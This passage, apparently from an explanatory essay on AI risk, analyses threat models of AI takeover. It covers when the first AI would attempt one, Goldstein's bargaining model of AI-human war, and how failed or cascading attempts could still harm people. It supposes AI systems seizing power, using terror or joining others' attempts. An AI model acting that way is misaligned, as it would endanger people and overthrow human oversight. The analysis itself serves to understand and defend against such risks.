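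If several AIs were considering a takeover, the first to act would probably be one that had underestimated the difficulty. Suppose success takes 100 units of resources, and each AI's estimate of this figure has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15. The lowest estimate averages 87 among three AIs, 77 among ten and 51 among a thousand. If each AI acts when it thinks it has enough, the first attempt will usually come too early. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that here the lowest estimate determines when the first attempt happens.

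An AI that understood the problem could add a margin to its estimate. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of a thousand estimates would average 76. But one incautious AI would be enough to start a conflict.

Misjudged strength can also prevent a peaceful settlement. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose, for example, that an AI and humanity dispute something worth 100. The AI has a 30% chance of winning all of it by force, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. The AI can expect 20 from a war and humanity 60, so both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40. But if the AI thinks its chance is 60%, it expects 50 from fighting and will reject any deal humanity would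 offer.

Goldstein thinks such errors are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. He also thinks both sides would have trouble committing to a deal. For example, an AI that expected to become much stronger might be unable to convince people it would keep its promises.

### What a failed attempt could do

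An AI's attempt to take over can fail and still be disastrous for people. In July 1936 a group of Spanish officers tried to seize power. They failed to take Madrid, Barcelona and much of the rest of the country, and the civil war that followed lasted almost three years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. A failed AI takeover could similarly damage systems that everyone depends on and leave nobody in control.

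An AI with a weak position might even treat people worse than one that was sure to win. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* notes that Cortés relied heavily on terror to intimidate his enemies and win over allies. It argues that an AI unsure of winning might do the same, while one that could easily overpower people would have no need to.

One attempt could also lead to others. Carlsmith points out that other AIs might join in to share the gains, or because they expected to be worse off if the first attempt failed. A war or natural disaster could also lead to several attempts, by making many of them more likely to succeed at the same time.

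A failed takeover attempt could still benefit people if it led them to improve their defences. According to one reply to Yudkowsky, a failure probably wouldn't prevent later attempts for long. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 64%. If people instead learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the chance that any attempt would succeed would stay below 10%, however many there were. But they would have to recognise each failure as an attempted takeover and keep enough control to act on what they learned.
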